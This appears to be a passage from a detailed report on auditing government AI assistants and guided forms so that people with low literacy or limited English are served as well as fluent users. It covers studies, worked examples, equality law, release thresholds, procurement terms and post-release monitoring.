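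Chalkidis and colleagues built a prototype in which a language model interprets what people type, while explicit rules choose the next question and determine the outcome. For example, if the prototype asks someone whether they live with a person who has Covid-19 and they reply "No way, it is my neighbor", it records "No". It shows this interpretation under the reply, with a button for correcting it.

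If one message seems to answer several questions, the prototype asks the user to confirm each inferred fact before using any of them. If the user changes an earlier answer, the prototype discards any unconfirmed facts, since they may have depended on the old answer.

The main remaining risk is that the model misreads a reply as a different valid answer. Suppose the form asks whether Elena gets Universal Credit and she types "we ask for it", meaning they have applied. The model might record "Yes". The rules would accept that answer and remove Tax-Free Childcare, which would be correct only if she were already getting Universal Credit. Elena could fix the mistake only if she read the line under her reply. Buttons are safer than typing for a question like this.

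Chalkidis and colleagues haven't yet measured the prototype's accuracy, but they plan to test it on invented cases reviewed by caseworkers. They also report that their diagrams of the rules become hard to follow beyond 20 to 30 activities, so a department might need a separate set of rules for each topic.

In Toles and colleagues' experiment, the program that chose the questions ran the eligibility rules on an empty record, stopped at the first missing fact, had a language model ask for that fact, and started again until the rules gave a result for every benefit. But a language model also wrote the program. The program improved the results, but they were still far too poor for a public service.

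They argue that hand-written forms are impractical when there are many benefits whose rules change often. Yet they wrote the rules for all 82 benefits by hand to create their answer key. A department with a few childcare schemes could do the same, as long as it paid someone to keep the rules up to date.

### Results from legal services

Legal services have used guided interviews for years. Salyzyn and colleagues studied one in Ontario that helps separating couples complete a long family court form. Between September 2019 and June 2020, 1,162 new users left the system through its normal exit. Of these, 927 (79.8%) had completed the form, 607 of them in one session.

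The true completion rate is probably lower, because the system did not count people who closed the browser tab. Of the 320 people who needed more than one session to finish, 284 first stopped in the section about their legal claims, where some questions require an explanation in the person's own words.

The researchers also watched 19 people complete either the guided version or the ordinary PDF form for an invented couple. Several people using the PDF thought "costs" meant moving expenses or general financial support, when it meant the legal costs of the case. The PDF's terms "applicant" and "respondent" also confused some people. The guided version replaced them with "your information" and "your partner's information". For child support, the guided version asked 12 smaller questions and generally got more detail than the PDF's open boxes.

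One participant still didn't know what "prejudgment interest" was after reading the definition, and others found the process long. All the participants were undergraduates fluent in English, so the study provides little evidence about people with low literacy. It is also too small to provide reliable error rates.

A legal aid organisation reported a larger change in a simpler measure, the share of applications it accepted. This rose from 35% to 53% after it replaced its web application form with a guided interview in July 2017 (CLA, 2019). But the interview also tells people immediately whether they should apply, so some who didn't qualify may have left before the organisation could count them. That would raise the acceptance rate even if no more people got help.

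### Where forms go wrong

Forms also require reading. If Elena's 13 questions average 12 words each, she reads about 150 words before she gets any result. A button that reads each question aloud would help, but some people will need a person beside them. In *Access to Justice*, Rhode, Eaton and Porto (2018) surveyed an Alaskan programme that gives people on low incomes limited help with family law, and concluded that it should offer more hands-on help with completing forms.

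A simple question can still confuse people if they don't know why it's being asked. Steenhuis and Harvey cite a study of a family court's triage tool in which users struggled with legal terms and didn't know how the court would use their answers. It may help to pair a sensitive question with a short reason, such as "We ask because the rules depend on your immigration status."

Fixed options work badly for people in unusual situations. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that people using a purely structured form must translate their situation into its categories, which is especially hard for people who do not know official procedures. For example, a grandmother who has looked after a child since last month may not know whether the child "usually" lives with her. Each question should therefore offer "none of these", with space to explain and a way to reach a person. The Oregon tool shows a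 phone number on every screen, including error messages.

A wrong branch is harder to notice. Suppose a designer reads that Universal Credit rules out Tax-Free Childcare and ends the form there. The single mother on Elena's wage would get a clear "no" and never learn about her 30 free hours or the help with costs. A long written answer might have mentioned them. The form doesn't show her the questions it skipped, so neither she nor a helper has reason to suspect a mistake.

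### Choosing between a form and free text

A department can put everyone through the full form, let people write freely and then ask only for missing facts, or rely on free text alone. As with clarifying questions, how well each option works depends heavily on how many people leave at each step. The next table uses invented figures for 100 fluent people and 100 people with low literacy. It assumes that 0.5% of the remaining fluent people and 2% of the remaining people with low literacy leave at each question, and that 96% of those who finish get a right answer. The results for free text alone come from the worked audit, in which nobody could leave.

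| Design | Fluent: finish | Fluent: right answer | Low literacy: finish | Low literacy: right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text alone | 100 | 84 | 100 | 71 | 13 points |
| Full guided intake | 94 | 90 | 77 | 74 | 16 points |
| Free text first, then missing facts | 97 | 93 | 80 | 77 | 16 points |

Both kinds of form help both groups, but the gap between them widens because people with low literacy abandon the forms more often. If about 2.3% of people with low literacy left at each question instead of 2%, they would get no more right answers from the full form than from free text alone.

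Starting with free text shortens the form more for people who write fluently. A fluent request that states the child's age, both jobs and both wages answers six of the 13 questions, leaving seven. Elena's shortest request answers only two, the child's age and whether she has a partner, leaving 11. So the people who find forms hardest get the longest ones, and more of them would leave before the end even if everyone were equally patient.

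Starting with free text is still the more sensible default for a general assistant. In the earlier example of service records, 70% of requests were about where to find a form, and people should not have to answer 13 questions to get a link. A full intake form makes more sense on a page devoted to one decision, where the rules are explicit and a mistake could cost someone a payment. Free text alone is suitable when the answer is the same for everyone, such as an office's opening hours.

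Alternatively, an assistant could link to the existing childcare calculator. That avoids maintaining two sets of rules, but people might have to re-enter facts they have already given. Passing a confirmed record to the calculator would prevent this.

### Rerunning the audit with the form

The auditor can begin without participants by entering each case file into the calculator as a complete record. Any wrong result means the rules contain a mistake. The set of case files needs at least one case for every branch, including the one for a single mother on Universal Credit, which 120 cases like Elena's would never reach.

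Next, the auditor randomly assigns fluent people and people with low literacy to the different designs and gives them case files to work from. Comparing each finished record with the case file shows which questions people misunderstood. If the record is right but the person plans the wrong next step, the problem is in the assistant's answer or in how the person read it.

The result must count everyone who starts the form, including those who leave before finishing. In the invented example, 96% of finishers in both groups got a right answer. An auditor who counted only finishers would therefore report that the full form had eliminated the gap, when the gap had grown to 16 points. Measuring how many people leave requires real users, because personas follow a preset stopping rule.

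Measuring small improvements takes many participants. To reliably detect a rise from 71% to 77%, the auditor would need more than 800 people with low literacy for each design. A smaller study can still show which questions make people hesitate or give up.

A limited public release can measure abandonment on a larger scale, provided the system records every start and the last question each person reached, even if they closed the tab. The records usually won't show who has low literacy, so they can show where people leave but not how much that differs between groups. Some people who leave may phone a helpline or see an adviser instead, so the auditor should follow up a sample to find out whether they got the help they wanted.

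## Deciding whether the remaining gap is acceptable

Even after a department adds clarifying questions, plain answers and guided forms, an assistant may still serve articulate people better. Existing forms, search pages, phone lines and officials also favour articulate people, so an assistant that does the same could make the service either more or less equal than it is today.

### How existing services treat people who write badly

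Researchers call the effort of dealing with the state *administrative burden*. It includes finding out that a benefit exists, completing forms, gathering evidence and coping with stigma. Much of this is harder for people who struggle to read and write. Policy in Practice estimates that about £24 billion in British benefits and other support goes unclaimed each year, according to Big Issue. An assistant that understands ordinary words could help people discover what they can claim. Josephine McCartney of The Childhood Trust also thinks asking a chatbot might remove some of the stigma.

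Officials don't treat all enquiries equally either. For *Roma and Bureaucrats*, Mikula and Montag (2023) sent 1,371 emails to 457 officials at Czech job centres, posing as men who had lost their jobs and wanted to know how to get unemployment benefit. Half the wordings were correct. The rest had grammatical errors, typing mistakes and untidy formatting, modelled on drafts by Salvation Army clients, who were often homeless.

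Officials answered 64% of the well-written emails and 48% of the badly written ones, although every email asked the same simple question and spelling doesn't affect what people are entitled to. They also answered 60% of emails from senders with typical Czech names and 53% from those with Roma names. The replies people got were about equally fast and long, so the main penalty was getting no reply.

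An assistant that answers everyone within seconds would avoid that penalty. But the experiment measured replies to emails in one country in 2019, and people who phone or visit an office may fare differently. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) found that emails in the United States from senders with Black-sounding names were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get an answer. Mikula and Montag review earlier work that found American officials equally responsive to rich and poor constituents. Unlike the Czech experiment, which varied the writing, those studies varied the sender's name or occupation.

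There is also evidence in favour of human staff. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, interviewed 16 people about a chatbot that takes reports of problems such as potholes in Atlanta, and analysed 144 comments from its users. Success depended heavily on phrasing. One person reporting a damaged sidewalk had to call it a street before the chatbot would open a case. Human staff could handle vague descriptions and ask fewer questions. The chatbot matched keywords, so a language model would probably do better. The study also didn't measure how accurate the staff were.

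Searching the web may also be a better alternative to an assistant than departments expect. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, people who used their normal sources did at least as well as those who used a chatbot.

A department therefore needs to test its existing channels the same way as the assistant. It can randomly assign fluent people and people with low literacy to the assistant or to the current website and phone line. Detecting a change in the gap takes many participants, because the calculation combines four success rates. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 1,200 per group.

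### When everyone gains but the gap widens

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 800 are fluent and 200 have low literacy. The table compares today's service with three possible assistants by the share of people who end up with the right next step, whichever channel they use.

| Service | Fluent | Low literacy | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 50% | 66% | 20 points |
| Assistant A | 88% | 60% | 82% | 28 points |
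| Assistant B | 80% | 66% | 77% | 14 points |
| Assistant C | 90% | 46% | 81% | 44 points |

Assistant A helps both groups but widens the gap. If the department rejected it for that reason and kept today's service, 20 people with low literacy would miss out on the right next step, and nobody would gain. Assistant C has a higher average than B, but leaves people with low literacy worse off than they are now. A department should reject C, however much the fluent group gains.

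The choice between A and B is harder. A helps 64 more fluent people than B, while B helps 12 more people with low literacy. There is no formula for weighing those gains, but the department can consider how much an error harms each group. Fluent people who get a wrong answer may be better able to spot it and try elsewhere.

The gap matters more when people compete for limited help. Suppose a fund awards 400 grants at random among everyone who applies correctly, and everyone who finds the right next step applies correctly. Today, 560 fluent people and 100 people with low literacy would apply, and the second group would expect about 61 grants. With Assistant A, 704 and 120 would apply, and the second group would expect only about 58, despite getting better advice.

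Closing another channel can also cancel a gain. Suppose that half of the people with low literacy use the phone line, where 70% get the right next step, and half go online, where only 30% do. Assistant A raises the online figure to 50%, which lifts the group's average from 50% to 60%. If the department then closes the phone line and the callers do only as well with the assistant as the people already online, the average falls back to 50%.

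### Handing a case to an adviser

Advisers can use an assistant too. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One group worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were right.

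| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers got most of the benefit from a chatbot that was right 80% to 93% of the time. A nearly perfect one added only three points, because caseworkers didn't always accept correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, even a perfect chatbot raised their accuracy only to 65%. They also could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was (the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04).

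On easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by about two-thirds. Asking an adviser to check an assistant's answers is therefore an unreliable safeguard. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact policy passage beside each answer, and are now studying whether that helps.

The experiment probably overstates how much a live chatbot would help, because the researchers chose the best available suggestions and caseworkers didn't have to write any requests. One real chatbot built for caseworkers like these answered 85% of a sample of these questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but 76% when they were open-ended.

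The study also leaves out what may be the main way advisers help people who struggle with wording. In a real interview, the caseworker has to draw the facts out of the client and then explain the answer, but in the study each question came with the client's circumstances on a card. The study shows that a good chatbot can make advisers more accurate, but not whether advisers reduce the advantage of articulate clients.

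GOV.UK Chat users can still call a helpline about complex cases, according to Big Issue, but they may not know that their case is complex. An assistant should offer an adviser when someone can't supply a fact that decides the outcome, rewords the same question twice, or mentions something urgent such as an eviction. A visible button is better than expecting people to ask for an adviser in the right words. The handover should include the person's original messages and the facts they have confirmed, so they don't have to explain everything again.

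Advisers' time is limited, and confident people may be quicker to claim it. The department should therefore record who reaches an adviser, as well as how many people do.

### Spanish speakers and SNAP websites

Researchers at Rutgers University reviewed the SNAP websites of all 50 US states and six other jurisdictions. Only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those worked in Spanish. Montana's was the only one that could check whether someone was likely to qualify.

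These counts date from 2024. *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2024), by the same team, reports that some chatbots gave equally good answers in English and Spanish. Others couldn't distinguish "when" from "how" in Spanish, or responded to simple Spanish questions with links to English pages. One did not recognise the word "SNAP" in Spanish conversations. A department that counted chatbots with these faults as a Spanish service would overstate what it offered.

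A site without a chatbot may serve Spanish speakers just as well if they can phone a bilingual member of staff. The review did not compare the chatbots with other channels or measure how many people got the help they needed. *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, August 2026) describes the team's own English and Spanish prototype, which the researchers tested for accuracy, readability and equal performance in both languages. It recommends clear routes to human help.

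### What the law requires in December 2026

Low literacy is not a protected characteristic in its own right in the UK, the US or the EU. Language has some protection, but it varies widely.

| | Is low literacy protected? | Is language protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Only indirectly, for example when it results from a disability | Indirectly, through nationality and ethnic or national origin |
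| United States | Only indirectly, for example when it results from a disability | Through some programme rules and state laws; its link to national origin is in dispute |
| European Union | Only indirectly, for example when it results from a disability | Named in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers only some situations |

In Great Britain, an English-only assistant could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if it puts people of a particular nationality or origin at a disadvantage. The department would then have to show that offering only English is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a practice disadvantages their group, but need not prove why. An audit that finds a gap could therefore be evidence against a department even if nobody has identified the cause.

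Service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, who may include people with severe dyslexia. Public bodies must consider the effects on equality when they buy and use technology. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the police. A department that buys an assistant without asking how it performs for different groups could face a similar challenge.

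Many public bodies in Scotland and Wales must also consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions. In Wales, separate standards require many public bodies to treat the Welsh language no less favourably than English.

**United States.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It doesn't mention language, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) that a San Francisco school district had broken the law by giving Chinese-speaking pupils no help to follow lessons in English. Federal agencies later treated poor service for people with limited English as possible discrimination by national origin, even if nobody intended it.

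The legal term for an unintended but unequal effect is *disparate impact*. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling stopped individuals from suing over it under Title VI (National Law Review), leaving enforcement to federal agencies. Most of the relevant agencies have now abandoned it. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in December 2025.

Three departments that fund benefits and health services followed in 2026. The Department of Agriculture, which funds SNAP, changed its rules on 17 June (PolicyRisk, *USDA Ends Unintentional Discrimination Penalties Overnight*). The Department of Labor's change took effect on 2 July (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026), and the health department's on 24 July (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned a similar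 change at the Education Department, arguing that discrimination isn't always explicit (AP, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

Federal language policy has moved in the same direction. In March 2025, an executive order made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 on access for people with limited English, according to the Department of Justice. Federal agencies now have instructions to minimise nonessential multilingual services, National Law Review reports. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its guidance for organisations it funds, although its notice says they must still comply with Title VI (AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026)). Guidance on pupils learning English had also been withdrawn by early November, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments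 Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

The Justice Department now argues that language is distinct from national origin. Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker* points out that the 2001 ruling did not address language access or change the underlying protections of Title VI. On the government's current reading, an assistant that serves Spanish speakers badly does not break Title VI for that reason alone. It could if officials used language to exclude people of a particular origin. Unequal results can still help prove that intent (Dorsey, 2025), but a court would normally need more than evidence that officials knew about the gap.

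SNAP has its own language rules. The U.S. Code requires states to follow federal regulations on bilingual staff and printed material in areas where many low-income households speak a language other than English. According to the CalFresh Guide, those regulations generally apply where 100 or more such households share a language. They don't clearly require a bilingual chatbot. The USDA (2024) said states must make vital information on digital platforms available in other languages, but it based this on Title VI rules that it has since narrowed.

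State law can require more. New Jersey agencies that serve the public must translate intake forms and eligibility information into seven languages, according to the *Language Access Progress Report 2025* (2025). The deadline for the last two languages was January 2026.

**European Union.** The Race Equality Directive bans direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in areas including social security and health care. It does not list language as a protected ground. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive did not cover an Austrian region's rule requiring non-EU nationals to prove basic German to get housing assistance, because the rule applied to all non-EU nationals alike.

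The Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination based on language or social origin, but it binds national governments only when they are implementing EU law. In cross-border social security cases, authorities can't reject an application for being written in another member state's official language. The EU's AI Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that tells Elena whether she qualifies comes closer to that category than one that only explains the rules, which may fall outside it.

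A department can therefore obey the law and still run a service that works badly for people with low literacy, so it needs its own standard for deciding whether a service is ready to release.

### Setting the threshold in advance

The department should publish the release rule before the audit begins, just as the auditor fixes the scoring rules beforehand. The rule should be stricter where errors could make someone lose money or their right to stay in the country. The limits below are illustrative.

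| Type of question | Rule for release |
|---|---|
| Finding a page, form or office | No group does worse than with existing channels, and the whole 95% interval for the gap is below 5 points |
| Eligibility, tax and deadlines | The same, plus a serious error rate below 1% in every group |
| Immigration status | The assistant links to a guided form or an adviser until it has met the rule for eligibility questions and a specialist has reviewed its mistakes |

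The rule uses the whole interval because a small audit can produce a low estimate by luck. This means that even an assistant with no gap needs a large enough audit to pass. With a flip rate of 10%, the 5-point limit requires about 310 case files, as calculated earlier, and a 2-point limit would require almost 2,000.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, limiting serious errors is more practical than requiring a tiny gap. If an assistant makes no serious errors in 300 independent cases from one group, the department can be 95% confident that its serious-error rate on similar cases is below 1%. With even one serious error, the assistant would fail this test. The assistant in the worked audit made serious errors on 10% of low-literacy requests, so it would fail by a wide margin.

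The rule should count answers that wrongly tell people they are not entitled to something separately from answers that wrongly tell them they are. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told Big Issue that he would be concerned if GOV.UK Chat gave information that put people off requesting social security. A person who is wrongly told "no" may never apply, so no official can correct the mistake. With tax or visas, a wrong "yes" can be worse, because someone might act on it and receive a penalty or lose their immigration status.

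If an assistant fails the rule for some topics, the department can still launch it for the others. It could also start as a tool for advisers, if tests with them show that it helps. A pilot can reveal faults before a chatbot reaches the public, as in the Australian scenario *Gap in user understanding*, but a pilot helps only if the department is prepared to delay the launch.

After release, the department should keep its phone line and face-to-face help at least until it knows who still depends on them and how those people would manage without them. GOV.UK Chat works only on phones with iOS 16 or Android 10 or later, so some people can't use it, however well they write.

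### Contract terms

A supplier may report only an average, so the contract should require results for each user group, including refusals and serious errors. An independent auditor should produce them with case files that the supplier hasn't seen. The contract should also give the department:

- the test copy needed to diagnose failures
- notice before any change to the model, its instructions, the filters or the search
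- the right to run the old and new versions side by side, and to return to the old one
- records of conversations that ended without an answer, with personal details removed

If the supplier earns a bonus for reducing calls to the helpline, it can earn that bonus as easily when the assistant makes people give up as when it helps them. Tying part of the payment to the success rate of the worst-served group would give the supplier a reason to improve that group's results.

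### Monitoring after release

Real users rarely tell an assistant how well they read, so the department can't measure the gap directly from its logs. It can watch for warning signs, but each has more than one explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone repeats or rewords a question | The answer missed the point, or the person wanted more detail | Read a sample of the conversations |
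| Someone leaves before getting an answer | The questions were too hard, or the person found help elsewhere | Invite a sample to say what happened, by phone as well as in writing |
| The assistant declines a request | The request was out of scope, or a filter misread it | Have staff label a random sample of refusals |

The department can compare how often the assistant declines requests with and without spelling mistakes. Suppose that in one week it declines 720 of 8,000 correctly spelt requests (9%) and 300 of 2,000 misspelt ones (15%). The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two sets of requests may cover different subjects, which could explain it. Staff should compare requests on the same topic before they attribute the difference to the filter.

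Spelling is only a rough guide to literacy, because phones correct many mistakes and educated people also type carelessly. Length is a worse guide, because the lower-status people in Bassignana and colleagues' survey wrote longer requests than the others.

### A new audit after each model change

A new model can raise the average score but lower one group's score. Suppose a newer version of the assistant in the worked audit raised its score on fluent requests from 101 to 108 but lowered its score on low-literacy ones from 85 to 84. The total would rise, but the gap would grow from 13.3 to 20 points.

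The auditor should therefore send the same requests to both the old and new versions and compare the results separately for each group. McNemar's test works too, with the two versions in place of the two wordings. A change to the search, the filters or the instructions can have as much effect as a new model, so the auditor should run the same check after any of these changes.

The frozen requests are cheap enough to rerun before every update. Tests with real participants cost more, so a department might repeat them once a year and whenever the assistant starts to ask different questions or cover a new type of decision. Each round should include some new case files, since the supplier may have seen earlier failures. If the new version fails the release rule for any group, the department should keep the old version running, provided the old version still passes under the current official rules.
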